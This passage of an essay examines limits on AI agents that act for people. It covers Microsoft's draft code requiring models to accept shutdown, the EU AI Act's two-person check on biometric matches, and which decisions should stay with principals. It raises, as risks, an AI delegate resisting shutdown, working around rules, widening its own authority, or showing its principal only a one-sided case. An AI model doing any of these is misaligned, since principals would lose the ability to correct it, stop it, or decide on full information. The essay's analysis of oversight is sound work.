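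A separate program can overlook a new danger too, so an AI delegate also needs a default for situations nobody planned for. It should be free to take steps it can undo and should ask before taking any others. US forces overseas may use any lawful weapon that nobody has restricted, but a firm can usually wait until morning for an answer when its purchasing agent meets something strange.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft that the company opened for public consultation in September 2026, covers how a model should behave when its goal conflicts with its limits. It applies to Microsoft's in-house AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a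 task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

These requirements support the first entry on the list, since an AI delegate that resists shutdown has taken control of its own authority. They would also help with the other entries, because any reservation is safer if the delegate does not try to get around it. But a code has an effect only if training makes models follow it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that it should guide development from 2027.

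For its current products, Microsoft uses more ordinary reservations. A separate code requires customers to keep appropriate human oversight of any decision by an application that could have a consequential impact on a person's legal or financial position. Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and manages files, states that sensitive actions need the user's explicit approval.

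Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a camera with a database. An organization may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras matched a visitor to a list of banned fans, a guard could not turn him away because of the match until two such people had confirmed it.

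The word "separately" matters because Citibank gained little from having three people who shared one belief. But the Act's preamble suggests that recording both checks in the system's logs could be enough, and a log cannot show whether the second guard looked at the face or only at the first guard's answer. The requirement also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies have the most use for this technology, so the exception could cover many of the most serious cases.

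The rules for this group of high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The date moved partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. The duties, including human oversight, did not change, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the EU has only delayed the problem. The two-person check is one of the easier requirements to defend, because it is narrow and a false match can lead to an innocent person losing his freedom.

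| Proposal | What an AI delegate may not do alone | Who decides instead | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation rights | Anything the user could not do herself | The user, or the platform if the AI agent is not certified | Economic model |
| Delegation envelopes | Anything outside rules that the institution approved | Whoever the rules name | Framework with untested hypotheses |
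| AULA | Widen its authority, create sub-agents beyond a written policy, or do any act that the documents reserve | A named person, with a second approval for some acts | Design with simulations planned |
| Microsoft's draft code | Resist shutdown or work around the rules | The people in control of the model | Draft, not yet used in training |
| Article 14(5) | Serve as the only basis for acting on a biometric match | At least two qualified people | Adopted, applies from December 2, 2027 |

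Most of these proposals provide a method for reserving decisions but leave someone else to choose which ones. That is reasonable for a general framework, since a bank and a bakery need different limits. But a busy firm may set a spending cap and forget to reserve decisions about bank details, sub-agents and deals with the AI agent's maker. A standard list that applies unless the principal changes it would protect such a firm better, as the list of hot powers protects people who sign a form without a lawyer.

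### Who judges better and who has the right to decide

AI agents are improving quickly, so decisions reserved only because an AI delegate might judge badly may not need to stay reserved. Other decisions should stay reserved however good the delegate's judgment becomes, because they are someone else's to make.

Shareholders vote on a proposed merger because the company is their investment. Most of them know less about the merger than the board does, and many never open the circular, but they don't lose the vote for being badly informed. Similarly, Dominick Ferrara could not have defended his transfers by proving that he would spend the money more wisely than the Salvation Army.

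Large payments and the appointment of sub-agents are on the list mainly because of doubts about competence, so a firm should relax those limits as evidence builds up. Evidence can build up quickly for routine acts. If an AI delegate makes 2,000 comparable payments without a serious error, the firm can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 0.15 percent. Rare decisions provide much less evidence. Five good decisions out of five are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45 percent at the same level of confidence, and a good record with invoices is poor evidence of how the delegate would handle a merger. Tests on past cases can help, though a model's training data may include the outcome of a famous merger.

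Decisions about gifts, inheritance and the future of the organization are on the list mainly because the right to make them belongs to particular people. But those people can usually delegate that right. Suppose the sole owner of a company understands the risks and wants an AI agent to decide whether to sell it. A blanket ban on delegation is hard to justify in her case because it would protect her from a choice that is hers to make. If the law where she lives allows it, an express grant that names the sale and sets a minimum price should be enough.

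The argument does not apply to many other cases. An owner with partners cannot hand over the partners' share of the decision. A public official cannot hand over a power that a statute gives to that official, and Blycha and colleagues point out that an output that no authorized officer has adopted may not be a decision. A landlord cannot delegate a right to risk a tenant's health, because it has no such right.

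Control over the AI delegate's own authority stays on the list for a different reason, which is that the delegate could use it to remove the owner's power to change her mind about anything else. An owner who lets an AI agent sell her company can normally change her mind until the sale, but she may lose that power if the agent can also change its own authority. Even if she trusts its judgment completely today, she might want to be able to stop it next year, when the software, its maker or her own wishes may have changed.

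The hardest cases are those in which other people suffer because the person with the right to decide has worse judgment than the AI. Suppose an AI system recognizes a dangerous heart rhythm more reliably than the doctor on duty, and patients die waiting for the doctor's approval. The doctor's own rights cannot justify leaving the decision with the doctor, because the heart is the patient's. Most patients would presumably want the system to decide. A hospital could ask them on admission whether the system may act at once, and could set a default for those who arrive unconscious. A doctor would still be able to stop the treatment.

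A right to decide also means little if the principal sees only what the AI delegate has chosen to show. A board that reads only a flawless ten-page case for selling a unit has formal authority over the sale but perhaps little real control. When a decision is reserved because it belongs to the principal, the AI delegate should present the best alternative and the strongest reasons against its proposal, and the principal should be able to get advice from someone who did not help write it.
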